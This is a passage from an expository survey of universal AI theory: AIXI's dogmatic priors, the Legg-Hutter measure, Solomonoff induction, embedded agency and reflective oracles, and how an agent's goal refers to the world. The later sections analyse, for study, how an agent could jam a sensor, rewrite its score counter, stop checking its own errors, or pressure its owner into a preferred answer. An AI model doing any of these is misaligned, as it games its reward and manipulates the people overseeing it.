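For example, let ε be 1/1,024 and let π be the policy of always pressing the left of two buttons. The left button pays 0.01 and the right one would pay 1. The agent calculates that pressing the right button is worth at most 1/1,025, about a tenth of what the left button pays, so it keeps pressing the left. After a million presses, the odds in favour of ν are still 1,024 to 1.

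This prior is close to the ordinary one by the usual standard. An ordinary program needs only about 10 extra bits to run on the dogmatic machine, so a passive forecaster would lose only about 10 bits by using this prior. But the same 10-bit difference can determine every action AIXI takes.

Rewarding AIXI for prediction doesn't prevent this. Suppose it gets a reward of 1 for each bit it guesses correctly, and π is a policy that gets only every third bit right. The average reward from π is 1/3, far above ε, so AIXI with the matching dogmatic prior also gets only a third of the bits right, fewer than the half it would average by guessing at random. An agent that looks only one step ahead avoids this problem, because whenever π is about to guess wrong, deviating from π can't reduce the agent's next reward.

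AIXI may still predict well in this example. Its predictions converge to the truth for the actions it takes, so it comes to expect the poor reward it gets. It can still give wrong answers because it believes that right answers would be punished. The construction should also work against a prediction-seeking agent, which tries to maximize the number of percepts it predicts correctly, if hell is a screen of random bits.

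Leike and Hutter describe a machine whose prior makes every policy optimal for an agent with a fixed lifetime of m steps. The machine reads the first m bits of each program as a key and uses the key to scramble the agent's actions. All keys have equal weight, so the agent expects the same percepts whatever it does, and AIXI's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties. The machine has no programs of m bits or fewer, which is a good reason to call it unnatural.

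Less contrived priors matter too. In Aslanides's simulated maze, a reward-maximising agent that treated each square as a separate unknown earned less than one whose prior specified that there was only one dispenser. The first agent kept exploring after finding the dispenser.

BayesExp's extra exploration overcomes a dogmatic prior, so its average shortfall goes to zero whichever universal Turing machine it uses. This standard of success is objective, but Leike and Hutter doubt that it is a good one. An agent can also meet it by entering an inescapable trap, where rewards may be very low but the best remaining policy is easy to find.

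### Scores that depend on the examiner

The Legg-Hutter measure uses the same kind of weights, so it has the same weakness. For example, an environment could give a reward of 1 for ever if the agent goes left at the first step, and 0 for ever if it goes right. If this environment gets 99.9 per cent of the weight and the ordinary mixture gets the rest, the score depends almost entirely on the first action. Every policy that starts by going left scores above 0.999, and every policy that starts by going right scores below 0.001.

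Leike and Hutter use this construction to give any particular AIXI a score close to 0 while other policies score close to 1, simply by looking at its first action and rewarding a different one. With a dogmatic prior, they can also bring any computable policy, even doing nothing, as close as they like to the highest score. AIXI is sure to get the highest score only when the agent and its examiner use the same machine.

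Pareto optimality doesn't require weighting environments, but every policy is Pareto optimal, so the criterion can't rank them. Leike and Hutter's proof uses only environments with finitely many states, so excluding more complicated ones would not change this.

Passive prediction is much easier to measure. If two machines can each imitate the other using c extra bits of program, the forecasters that use them never differ by more than c bits in total log loss, whatever weights the measure gives to different worlds. The measure can't objectively rank those two forecasters, but given enough data it can rank both above one that keeps falling further behind.

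### Can anything beat Solomonoff induction?

Sterkenburg argues that universality gives hardly any guidance about how to predict. All universal forecasters converge to the truth in every computable world, so we can't use this property to choose between them. We also can't use it to choose between forecasters that a computer can run, because none of them has it.

Sterkenburg points out that any computable forecaster counts as an approximation of Solomonoff induction on some reference machine, namely one that runs this forecaster before anything else. To rule out such machines, we would have to argue for a particular one, which looks much like arguing for a particular assumption about the world. He concludes that we do better to examine the assumptions of each learning method directly.

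Ebtekar and colleagues agree that any preference can be described as a preference for simplicity in a suitable language. They therefore ask which forecasters are accessible to us, instead of looking for an absolute notion of simplicity. Their reference machine can consult a store of information, q, that contains everything the observer already has. For example, the text of *Hamlet* is accessible to a computer with an internet connection, because a short command downloads it, but next year's share prices are not. Anyone who prefers a different reference machine can put an interpreter for it into q.

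Let $M^q$ be Solomonoff induction with access to q, and let L be total log loss. For any rival forecaster $\mu_p$ with program p, and any sequence x, they prove that

$$L(M^q,x)-L(\mu_p,x)\;\le\;\log_2\frac{M^{p,q}(x)}{M^q(x)}$$

up to a constant that depends only on the underlying machine. $M^{p,q}$ is Solomonoff induction with access to both p and q. The right side is therefore the number of bits that Solomonoff induction would save by reading the rival's program, or the information about x that p contains and q lacks.

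Suppose x records whether it rains on each of the next 365 days, and nothing in q helps to predict this. A rival program that already contained the results for 100 of those days could lead by about 100 bits. A rival with a million bits of code unrelated to the weather could lead by no more than the constant. An older bound depended on the total information in the program, so it would have allowed this second rival a lead of up to a million bits.

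A second theorem shows that a program of r bits that generates rivals, even with access to random numbers, produces on average a rival with at most about r bits of information about x. So the only way to beat $M^q$ by much is to build in information about the data.

The two positions are largely compatible. Ebtekar and colleagues establish that an observer with unlimited computing power has no option much better than $M^q$, though they admit that $M^q$ may still predict badly. Their theorem holds for every universal machine and every q, with different constants, so it does not determine a unique set of weights. It also does not affect Sterkenburg's point about computable forecasters. Anyone defining predictive ability this way would have to choose a body of information instead of a universal machine alone. That choice is easier to defend because we can point to what people actually know,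 but observers who know different things will still rate the same forecaster differently.

Even when the available information is the same, past data can be treated either as background in q or as the start of the sequence. After a long enough run of zeros, a forecaster that had to predict each zero assigns a probability near zero to the next symbol being a 1. A forecaster that starts with those zeros in q always keeps that probability at or above some fixed minimum. Ebtekar and colleagues explain that the first forecaster limits its loss over the whole sequence, while the second limits its loss on only the new part.

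Ebtekar and colleagues' theorem also applies only to log loss, and it fails if we count correct predictions instead. Putnam's construction gives a sequence on which Solomonoff induction guesses every bit wrong. Either always guessing 0 or always guessing 1 would get at least half the bits right, although neither rule contains any information about the sequence. No computable process generates this sequence, and Ebtekar and colleagues suspect that a different bound would cover such cases. For now, their defence doesn't extend to an agent whose goal is to maximise the number of its correct predictions.

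### An agent that grades itself

An agent that pursued predictive ability would need to know how well it predicts. It can compute its past record by counting, but no algorithm can compute its ability under the universal prior, which is a sum over infinitely many programs. Even comparing its record with that of Solomonoff induction is difficult.

Ebtekar and colleagues describe how to approximate the comparison by running all programs in parallel and giving longer ones less time. Each time another program prints the record x, the agent adds that program's weight to its estimate of M(x). The estimate never falls, and it converges to the true value.

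Suppose the agent has lost 700 bits on a record of 1,000 bits, and the programs it has found so far show that M(x) is at least $2^{-600}$. The agent then knows that it is at least 100 bits behind Solomonoff induction. But a 50-bit program that has run for years without finishing the record may finish it tomorrow, which would raise the known gap to at least 650 bits. No general method can rule this out, because no algorithm can identify all the programs that will never produce more output. Waiting until every program of a given length has either finished or shown that it never will doesn't help, because the time required grows faster than any computable function of the length.

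The agent can therefore prove that it is far behind, but it has no general way to prove that it is close. It has to rely on an estimate of the gap that is never too large but may be far too small. If its designers made minimizing this estimate the goal, the agent would do best to stop looking for programs, because each new program it found that printed the record would raise the estimate.

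## Can AIXI represent itself as part of the world?

AIXI gives no weight to any world that contains AIXI, however we choose the weights of the universal prior. Its hypotheses are programs that receive actions from outside the program and return percepts. A real agent would be a machine inside the world, and its computations would follow the same laws as everything else.

### An agent outside its world

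Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant explain the difference in *Embedded Agency* (2019) with two imagined players. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He is clever enough to hold every possible game in his mind, and he never has to think about himself because nothing in the game can change him. Emmy plays real life. She is smaller than her world, so she can't hold a detailed model of it. She is also made of the same kinds of parts as the rest of the world, so events can alter or break her, and her own future actions are among the facts about the world.

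Like Alexei, AIXI is a dualistic agent. Its equation treats actions as inputs to the programs, so no hypothesis has to explain where the actions come from. The equation also takes a maximum at every future step, which assumes that AIXI will always be there to pick the best action. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes this as a belief that nothing in the environment can overwrite the agent's policy.

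We can't fix this by adding a hypothesis in which AIXI is part of the world, because AIXI's hypotheses are all computable and AIXI is not. For the same reason, AIXI has no hypothesis about a world containing a second AIXI. Genewein and colleagues list both gaps among the theory's shortcomings.

A real machine would only approximate AIXI, and an approximation is an ordinary program. AIXI could therefore represent a world that contains such a machine, but this doesn't help the machine represent itself. AIXI*tl*, for instance, considers only programs that run for at most $t$ units of time, while its calculation takes about $t\cdot 2^l$. A program that simulated a world with AIXI*tl* in it, step by step, would exceed the time limit. AIXI*tl* is therefore missing from its own hypothesis class too, unless some much faster program predicts what it will do.

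### The anvil

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Rob Bensinger drew a practical objection from this, which Bensinger developed in 2014. An agent like AIXI might let an anvil fall on its own computer, because in all its hypotheses its actions come from a computation that nothing can reach or destroy.

The objection is correct about how AIXI represents itself, but AIXI can still expect bad results from the anvil. Some of its programs stop producing percepts, and if rewards run from 0 to 1, AIXI values such a future no more than one with zero reward at every step. A program that doesn't contain AIXI could describe the accident's effect by simulating a room with a robot and an anvil, printing whatever the robot's camera transmits, and stopping when the anvil lands.

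The same goes for partial damage. A program could model a blow to the robot's computer by ignoring the agent's actions from then on and moving the robot as a broken computer would. AIXI would mistake the damage for a loss of control over its limbs, but it would predict its rewards correctly.

AIXI's choice then depends on how much weight such programs have. Suppose it has 100 steps left and gets a reward of 0.5 at each. Standing under the anvil would raise this to 0.6, unless the anvil falls and ends all rewards at once. If p is the share of the weight held by programs in which the rewards end, the expected total reward is 60 × (1 − p) for standing there and 50 for staying away. AIXI will therefore stand under the anvil if p is below one sixth.

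Experience does not raise p directly, because each new percept rules out the programs that had predicted silence by then, and no percept can confirm that percepts have ended. AIXI has to rely on indirect evidence, such as dents in its casing or other machines that stop working when something crushes them. A short program that applies the same physics to every machine would predict that crushing AIXI's own machine would stop it too. This evidence could be enough if AIXI gathers it before first encountering an anvil, which a careful designer could arrange. The objection therefore shows that AIXI is wrong about what it is and may need protection early on, but not that it would inevitably destroy itself.

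### When the agent's choice is a fact about the world

The anvil is only one difficulty for an agent inside its world. *Embedded Agency* lists four features of such an agent. It has no clear boundary where inputs and outputs cross, it is smaller than its environment, it can reason about itself and improve itself, and it consists of parts like those around it. Demski and Garrabrant divide the resulting research into four overlapping problems:

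- decision theory: how to compare actions when one's own action is a fact about the world
- embedded world-models: how to model a world that is too large to fit in one's head
- robust delegation: how to build a more intelligent successor that still serves one's goals
- subsystem alignment: how to avoid creating parts of oneself that work towards other ends

Their main example for decision theory is the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent that cares only about money can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. The choice is trivial for a dualistic agent, which treats each action as a possible input and compares the results. But an agent that can predict its own behaviour may know that it will take the $10. The probability of any result given that it takes the $5 is then zero divided by zero, so the agent can't work out what would happen if it took the $5.

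Reasoning by proof can also fail in a stranger way. Suppose the agent searches for a proof that taking the $5 would bring it more money than taking the $10. If it finds one, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. Let P be the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0".

If P had a proof, the agent would find it and take the $5. The first half of P would then be true. The second half would also be true, because the agent would not have taken the $10, and in logic "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. So a proof of P would make P true. By Löb's theorem, if we can prove that a proof of a statement would make it true, we can also prove the statement itself. P therefore has a proof, and an agent that searches for long enough finds it and takes the $5.

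No machine can be sure that its hardware will work, but this uncertainty is not enough to solve the problem. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. Because damaged circuits would lead to many other bad results, the agent forms a definite but misleading expectation that the right path would be terrible, and it keeps going left. Another remedy is to make the agent take each action now and then so that it can learn what follows, provided it faces similar choices often enough.

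### Predicting actions along with percepts

The most direct way to put AIXI inside its world is to use Solomonoff induction to predict its actions as well as its percepts. Researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that this fails. Wyeth and Hutter analysed the resulting agent, which they call joint AIXI.

Joint AIXI treats its history as one sequence of alternating actions and percepts, and applies Solomonoff's mixture M to the whole of it. After a history h and an action a, it gives a percept e the probability

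$$\frac{M(hae)}{M(ha)}$$

and plans with these probabilities just as AIXI plans with its own. AIXI's programs take each action as given, so an action alone never changes their weights. Joint AIXI's programs have to predict the action too, so each action shifts weight towards the programs that expected it.

This can prevent the agent from learning even a very simple world. Suppose there are two buttons, 0 and 1, and the world returns the number of the pressed button as the reward. AIXI has a short program for this world, and its total log loss on the percepts can't exceed roughly the length of that program, whatever buttons it presses. Joint AIXI has no such guarantee. Wyeth and Hutter apply a 2011 theorem by Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane to show that for some sequences of button presses, joint AIXI's probability for the correct reward keeps dropping below some fixed level less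 than 1, so its total loss grows without limit.

Under one hypothesis, for example, the actions are coin tosses and each reward copies the latest action. This hypothesis predicts every reward correctly, but it gives each action a probability of only one half, so after 100 actions its weight has fallen by a factor of $2^{100}$. Programs that predict the actions better can end up with more weight, even if they are about to stop producing output.

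Normalising M removes the failure. Leike and Hutter used the same rescaling to correct the entropy-seeking agent. Suppose M gives the correct reward a probability of 0.6 and the wrong one 0.01, while the remaining 0.39 goes to programs that stop producing output. Normalisation raises the correct reward's probability to 0.98. Wyeth and Hutter prove that with this change, joint AIXI's predictions converge to the truth in every deterministic computable world, whatever actions it takes.

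Together, the two results explain the failure in the world with two buttons. Since the normalised probability of the correct reward approaches 1, the probability of the wrong reward must become negligible by comparison. Without normalisation, joint AIXI therefore comes to expect either the correct reward or no further percept, and the probability it assigns to the second never becomes negligible. Normalising makes it ignore that possibility, but also removes its only way of representing a history that ends, which it would need to recognise the anvil as a threat.

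Wyeth and Hutter prove this failure only for actions that an adversary chooses to defeat the predictor. They assume an adversary because joint AIXI's choices, like AIXI's, come from a process outside its hypothesis class, so they could find no useful guarantee about them. But joint AIXI would choose its own actions, and it may never produce a sequence that defeats its predictor. In the world with two buttons, the best policy is to press 1 every time. If joint AIXI did this, its whole history would be computable, and its predictions would converge without any normalisation. Nobody knows whether joint AIXI learns to behave well in reasonable worlds.

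The positive result doesn't establish how fast the predictions converge. Wyeth and Hutter also think it is unlikely to extend to worlds with chance events, but they leave the question open.

### The grain of truth

Joint AIXI lacks a guarantee because its hypothesis class does not include its own behaviour. An agent has a grain of truth if its hypothesis class includes the true world with some positive weight. For an agent that predicts its whole history, the true world includes the agent's own policy. If the agent has a grain of truth, its forecasts of the entire future eventually match the true probabilities. Its expected total log loss is also at most −log w higher than that of a forecaster who knows those probabilities, where w is the starting weight of the true world. Both results hold even if the world contains other agents that keep learning and changing.

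The condition is hard to meet when two agents predict each other. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes a two-player game in which each player has a list of policies that the other might follow. The first player works out the best response to everything on its list, but this response may not be on the second player's list. If we add it, the second player's beliefs change, and it may choose a new response that isn't on the first player's list. Adding that one changes the first player's response again. We need a class of policies that already contains the best responses of agents who reason about that class.

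More powerful programs do not solve the problem by themselves. Suppose every program could use an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no computer can answer. The programs could describe worlds that contain ordinary AIXI. But an AIXI that considered all these new programs would have to answer similar questions about programs that use the oracle, so it would need a stronger oracle and would again be missing from its own hypothesis class.

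### Reflective oracles

In 2015, Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano found a way to avoid this series of ever stronger oracles. Their reflective oracle answers questions about machines that can use the same oracle. Each question is whether a machine T, given an input h, outputs 1 with a probability greater than some number p. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is smaller. If the probability equals p, the oracle may answer at random.

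The random answers prevent a paradox. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* gives the example of a machine that asks the oracle whether it will output 1 with a probability greater than one half, and then does the opposite of what the oracle predicts. If the oracle always answered yes, the machine would always output 0, and if it always answered no, the machine would always output 1, so either answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin, the machine outputs 1 with a probability of exactly one half. Since this is neither greater nor smaller than one half, the oracle may answer at random. If the threshold is 0.7 instead, the oracle can answer yes 30 per cent of the time, and the machine then outputs 1 with probability 0.7. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano proved that some oracle gives consistent answers about all machines at once.

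The oracle also handles machines that may run forever without output. For example, if a machine outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise never outputs anything, the oracle answers as if the probability of a 1 were some number from 0.3 to 0.5. This divides the missing 0.2 between the two outputs, in any proportion, so every machine gets an ordinary probability measure.

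An agent can now use the oracle to predict and to plan:

1. It finds any machine's probability of outputting 1 by repeatedly halving the range. It asks whether the probability is greater than 1/2, then whether it is greater than 1/4 or 3/4, and so on. Ten questions locate the probability to within about a thousandth.
2. It combines the predictions of all oracle machines into a weighted mixture. An oracle machine can carry out this calculation, so the mixture belongs to the class it covers.
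3. It compares actions by asking the oracle. If the values of two actions differ by d, on a scale from 0 to 1, it considers a machine that outputs 1 with a probability of (1 + d)/2 and asks whether this is greater than one half. The oracle answers yes if the first action is better and no if it is worse, and it may break a tie at random.

The whole agent, called reflective AIXI, is therefore an oracle machine. If an oracle machine can also run the rest of the world, then a world containing one or more of these agents is itself an oracle machine and is in the hypothesis class. This gives reflective AIXI a grain of truth even when it meets other agents of its kind.

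In 2016, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein showed that at least one reflective oracle is limit computable. Wyeth and Hutter point out that reflective AIXI therefore has a randomised algorithm that can be stopped at any time for a provisional answer and gets closer to the right one the longer it runs. Researchers have no equally good result for ordinary AIXI unless it accepts slightly worse actions, even though reflective AIXI considers a larger class of worlds. The difference arises partly because a reflective oracle can assign missing probability arbitrarily, so it doesn't have to determine which machines will never produce an output.

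Wyeth and Hutter call reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach to embedded agency. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* still classes reflective AIXI as a decoupled agent, because it doesn't treat its own actions as evidence about the world. Whether an agent treats its actions as evidence matters in practice when it meets a copy of itself.

### What an agent's own choice tells it about others

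The agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* form beliefs about "universes", which are hypotheses that generate both the agent's actions and its percepts, as in joint AIXI. A universe may contain other agents. After each action, the agent gives more weight to the universes that predicted the action, then uses the new weights to predict the percept. As in the five-and-ten problem, this update works only if the agent gave every action a positive probability beforehand. The agents meet this condition because their universes are varied enough never to rule out an action.

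The prisoner's dilemma shows how an action can be evidence. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets 0.

Suppose an agent has conclusive proof that the other player is an exact copy of itself. Causal decision theory judges an action by its effects. The agent's choice doesn't affect its twin's, and defecting gives a payoff 1 higher than cooperating whatever the twin does, so the agent should defect. Evidential decision theory judges an action by how good an outcome it is evidence for. If the agent cooperates, it can infer that its twin cooperates too, which gives it a payoff of 2. If it defects, it can infer that its twin also defects, which gives it a payoff of 1. The agent should therefore cooperate.

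Agents can also reach this point without proof. Suppose they play repeatedly but care only about the current round, so neither fears later punishment. Each initially assigns a 10 per cent probability to the other being its copy and 90 per cent to the other being unrelated. For simplicity, assume each agent thinks that both it and an unrelated player are equally likely to cooperate or defect in each of the first five rounds.

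The agents are in fact copies, so they always make the same choice. A copy matches the agent's choice with probability 1, and an unrelated player does so with probability one half. The odds that the other player is a copy therefore double every round, from 1:9 at the start to 16:9 after four rounds.

| Rounds played | Belief that the other is a copy | Expected reward for cooperating | Expected reward for defecting |
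|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1.10 | 1.90 |
| 1 | 18% | 1.18 | 1.82 |
| 2 | 31% | 1.31 | 1.69 |
| 3 | 47% | 1.47 | 1.53 |
| 4 | 64% | 1.64 | 1.36 |

Both agents defect four times and then cooperate forever. Cooperating becomes the better choice once an agent assigns a probability above one half to the other player being its copy. This threshold doesn't depend on how likely an unrelated player is to cooperate.

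The result depends on the prior, because some unrelated players would also defect in every round against a defector. If the agents had given such players more than a ninth of the weight they assigned to unrelated players, a long run of mutual defection would never have convinced the agents that they were copies, and they would have defected forever.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* argues that the universal prior favours the belief in copies. If a policy takes 100 bits to describe, two unrelated policies of that length take about 200 bits, while two copies take little more than 100. More generally, suppose that a universe λ consists of the agent's policy π and an environment ν. The degree of similarity between them is

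$$S=\log_2\frac{w(\lambda)}{w(\pi)\,w(\nu)}$$

where w is the prior weight. S is zero if the policy contains no information about the environment, and about 100 bits for the two copies. The limit on log loss would then let an agent with separate beliefs about itself and its environment fall 100 bits further behind a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. Its actual loss need not be higher by that much, or at all, but averaged over the prior it can't be lower.

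The agents' forecasts do not settle which decision theory is right. A causal reasoner could start from the same mixture of universes and also expect its twin to match its choice, but it would not use the action it was considering as evidence when comparing its options. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* adopts evidential reasoning because it makes more cooperation possible and because current AI models estimate the same kind of conditional probabilities. These are reasons to study such agents, but they would not persuade someone who thinks a choice should depend only on its effects.

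A dualistic agent can also reach the same cooperation through a false belief. It could have the hypothesis that the world copies its action and presents the copy as the other player's move. Each round in which the two players' moves match supports this hypothesis. The agent would then cooperate because it thought this caused the other player to cooperate. It could never find out from its percepts alone that it was wrong.

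### What remains idealised

A grain of truth ensures that an agent predicts well what actually happens, but it need not correct the agent's beliefs about actions it never takes. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that, in general environments, for any set of deterministic policies there are beliefs that make each policy look optimal and that experience never contradicts. Dogmatic priors can therefore trap agents that predict themselves, just as they can trap AIXI.

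A reflective oracle also supplies invented output when a program produces no more of its own, so an agent that relies on it can't represent a history that ends. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proposes the reflective universal inductor instead, which answers questions about its own mixture of universes and leaves the probability that output stops out of its predictions. This is closer to Solomonoff induction and allows for universes that end. But all agents must share the same prior, and each can consult the oracle only a limited number of times per action, which limits how many steps ahead it can plan.

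Agents that plan only a short way ahead need a further assumption to act as well as agents that plan ahead without limit. Self-AIXI's convergence to AIXI relied on such an assumption, but *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* reports that mixtures with Solomonoff's prior don't satisfy it. The paper's agents don't need the assumption if they plan further ahead as time goes on.

Genewein and colleagues say that this work has addressed both gaps they list, AIXI's inability to consider itself embedded and its inability to consider other AIXIs. That is a fair claim about the hypothesis class, but the agents still exchange definite actions and percepts with the rest of the universe, and their calculations take no time or energy. One of their hypotheses could include an anvil that ends the sequence of percepts, but the theory does not specify which physical object does the agent's thinking.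 Orseau and Ring go further and make the agent a string of bits in the world's memory, though Wyeth and Hutter doubt that so few assumptions can yield a useful theory.

The most serious idealisation is unlimited computation. Wyeth and Hutter say this makes it unclear how reflective AIXI would treat improvements to itself. A real agent might rewrite its code to think faster, but an agent that already completes infinite calculations between percepts would gain nothing from this.

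Unlimited computation also avoids the problem that Emmy's size creates. The agents above compare complete descriptions of the universe and discard those that fit the facts badly. Emmy can't store even one complete, accurate description, so every hypothesis she can consider is false in some detail, and she may not have time to work out what it implies. Logical induction, which Genewein and colleagues list among the alternatives to AIXI, addresses part of this problem by assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that a reasoner hasn't had time to prove or refute.

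## What does an embedded agent's goal refer to?

In AIXI's equation, a reward is a symbol in a history, and a correct prediction is a match between two such symbols. A history is a mathematical object, but a machine inside the world has only physical traces of one, such as the state of a sensor or a memory register, and these traces may not match. Anyone who gives such a machine a goal has to decide which trace the goal refers to.

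### Three readings of a score

Suppose a machine forecasts each day whether it will rain. A gauge on the roof reports "wet" or "dry", and a counter in the machine's memory goes up by one whenever the report matches the forecast. After 1,000 days the counter stands at 800. The machine's goal could be to get the weather right, to match the gauge or to raise the counter. We can't tell which from the record, because all three goals gave the same score every day.

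The possible interpretations of the goal give different scores once the machine can interfere with the gauge or the counter of correct forecasts. Suppose it rains on 30 per cent of days. If the machine jammed the gauge at "dry" and always forecast "dry", its forecasts would match the gauge every day but the weather on only 70 per cent of days. Or it could go on forecasting as before and rewrite the counter so that it goes up every day, whether or not the forecast is right.

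| Goal | Days it succeeds, without interfering | Days it succeeds, jamming the gauge | Days it succeeds, rewriting the counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get the weather right | 80% | 70% | 80% |
| Match the gauge | 80% | 100% | 80% |
| Raise the counter | 80% | 100% | 100% |

Reward has the same three readings. If a person presses a button that sends a signal down a wire to a register, "reward" could mean the press, the signal or the contents of the register.

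The machine can find out what the counter does next by jamming the gauge for a day, but it can't learn from any experiment on the gauge which of the three results its designers wanted.

AIXI's equation is unambiguous because it counts the symbols that the agent receives. In a physical machine, the closest equivalent is the contents of the register, which may not be what the designers cared about. Letting utility depend on the whole history doesn't help. Mennen (2012), in *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*, objects that such a function still takes in only what the agent can see, so the agent would tamper with its input.

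Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Memory issues of intelligent agents*, point out that a real agent's memory is a physical part of its environment, so the environment can modify it. An agent that checks its memory to score its predictions could raise its score by changing its record of what it predicted.

### Learning which goal was meant

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed that the agent should learn its goal instead of starting with a fixed one. The agent has a pool of possible utility functions and a probability for each. As *Value learners and wireheading* explains, it also has rules for updating these probabilities from its history. The utility of a history h is then an average over the pool:

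$$u(h)=\sum_{U}P(U\mid h)\,U(h)$$

Suppose the forecasting machine's pool contains all three goals, with a probability of 90 per cent for the weather and 5 per cent each for the gauge and the counter. Jamming the gauge is then worth 0.73 per day and ordinary forecasting 0.80, so the machine leaves the gauge alone. It would still rewrite the counter, which is worth 0.81, because doing so doesn't lower its score under the other two goals.

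The difficulty is in the updating rule, P(U | h). The 1,000 days of forecasts fit all three goals equally well, so evidence favouring one goal has to come from somewhere else, such as what the designers say. The agent may be able to influence that evidence.

*Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) examines when an agent has a reason to influence what it learns about its goal. Suppose a robot thinks its owner is equally likely to want tea or coffee. It makes excellent coffee and mediocre tea, so serving coffee is worth 1 if the owner wants coffee, and serving tea is worth 0.6 if the owner wants tea. The wrong drink is worth nothing. If the robot asks openly, it can expect 0.8. It could instead pressure the owner into saying "coffee".

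If the updating rule takes every answer at face value, pressure is worth 1, and the robot will use it. If the rule treats an answer given under pressure as no evidence, the robot remains unsure and serving coffee is worth only 0.5, so it does better to ask openly. This second rule works, but someone has to write it to cover every kind of pressure the robot might think of.

Armstrong also presents an "indifferent" agent that has no motive for manipulation. In the example, we could make the robot indifferent by adding 0.4 to the value of serving a tea drinker, so that both answers are worth 1. The robot would then gain nothing by pressing for coffee, but it would also have no reason to find out the truth or to prefer an honest answer to a forced one.

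### Utility from a model of the world

Bill Hibbard looked for a way to make the goal refer to the world from the start. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012), he describes his dogs, which are out of sight as he writes. He believes they are resting in the kitchen and judges that they are reasonably happy. He bases this judgement on his mental model of the house, not on anything he can see, and he would avoid any delusion that made the model less accurate.

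Hibbard's agent works in the same way. It first finds the most probable model q of its environment, given its history, and then computes utility from the model's internal states:

$$u(h)=\sum_{z}P(z\mid h,q)\,u_q(h,z)$$

Here z is a possible sequence of those states.

In one of his examples, the world contains what amounts to a switch. Every four steps the switch takes a new random position, which it keeps for the next three. The agent gets a utility of 1 each time it correctly guesses the switch's next position. It can also replace what it sees with anything it likes. If the agent watches the switch, it is right on three steps out of four and on half of the rest, for an average of 0.875. If it always replaces what it sees, it is right half the time. The agent therefore watches the switch, whereas an agent that only had to predict its own percepts would choose fake ones.

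The protection is incomplete. Once the agent has seen the switch change, it knows the position for the next three steps, so it has no reason to keep watching until the next change. Hibbard accepts the more general point that an agent with an accurate model of a deterministic world no longer needs to observe anything.

Hibbard's other example shows how a goal can refer to something the agent never sees. Two visible bits run through a repeating series of seven patterns, with a 1 per cent chance of a disturbance at each step. The agent can overwrite both bits for a while. When it stops, the series usually continues from where it would have been, so something else in the environment must store the position in the series. Two bits have only four states, too few for a series of seven, so there must be at least a third bit. Hibbard checked 1,458 simple sets of rules by computer, and only one fitted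 the undisturbed series. The agent's utility function refers to "the environment variable that is not observed", and in the learned model this description matches the third bit.

The matching may fail outside such small worlds. A description like "rain" could match water falling from the sky or water in the gauge, and if the gauge has never been wrong, a simple model may have one variable for both. Hibbard concedes that a description may match nothing in the model, or several things, and that the variable it matches is part of the model, not the world. He expects designers to know enough about the physical world to write descriptions that work. He gives examples but no proof for a broad class of agents.

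Hibbard's design gives an agent with a prediction goal a reason to keep observing the world, but it doesn't stop the agent from making the world easier to predict. In both examples the agent's actions have no effect on the hidden state of the world, so the problem doesn't arise there. If the agent could glue the switch in one position, it would guess correctly every time and score 1 instead of 0.875, without replacing any percepts.

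### When the model changes

A goal that refers to parts of an agent's model may no longer refer to anything when the agent replaces that model. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of states or things that a model contains. He imagines an agent built to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. When the agent adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined, it no longer has anything to apply that definition to.

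De Blanc's remedy is to translate the goal. The agent constructs a map φ that gives, for each state s of the new model, the probability that it corresponds to each state s′ of the old one. The new utility function is then

$$U_{\text{new}}(s)=\sum_{s'}\phi(s'\mid s)\,U_{\text{old}}(s')$$

The agent also needs a map in the other direction. It chooses the two maps to make the models as interchangeable as possible. If the agent translates a state into the other model, works out the effect of an action there and translates the result back, it should get nearly the same forecast as it would from the original model alone. The two models should also make the same predictions about what the agent will see.

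De Blanc tried this on an agent in a corridor. The agent can move left or right and see whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. It believes the corridor has four cells, then discovers there are five. A computer search found the correspondence in the first row below. The third row applies the same map to a goal that de Blanc did not consider.

| Cell in the new model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
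|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corresponding old cell | 1 | 2 | 2 or 3, about equally | 3 | 4 |
| Utility if the goal was the right end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility if the goal was the second cell | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |

The goal of standing at the right end stays the same, because the agent can see the end in both models. An agent whose goal was to stand in the second cell now also gives the middle cell partial value, equal to that of an even chance of standing in cell 2 or cell 4. These results come from the best of ten runs of a search that found several different answers. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models.

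The method also produces a translation when nothing in the new model corresponds to the goal. Suppose Tegmark's AI, whose goal is for souls to go to heaven, learns that there are no souls. Its old model had two permanent states, "saved" and "lost", which looked the same from outside, and its new model replaces them with one state. The best map by de Blanc's criterion sends the new state half to "saved" and half to "lost". Every action then has a utility of one half, so the goal no longer favours any action.

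De Blanc observes that a goal about percepts, such as AIXI's, avoids the crisis because the set of possible percept sequences stays the same when the model changes. He finds this unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent care about the world, and percepts are only a proxy for it.

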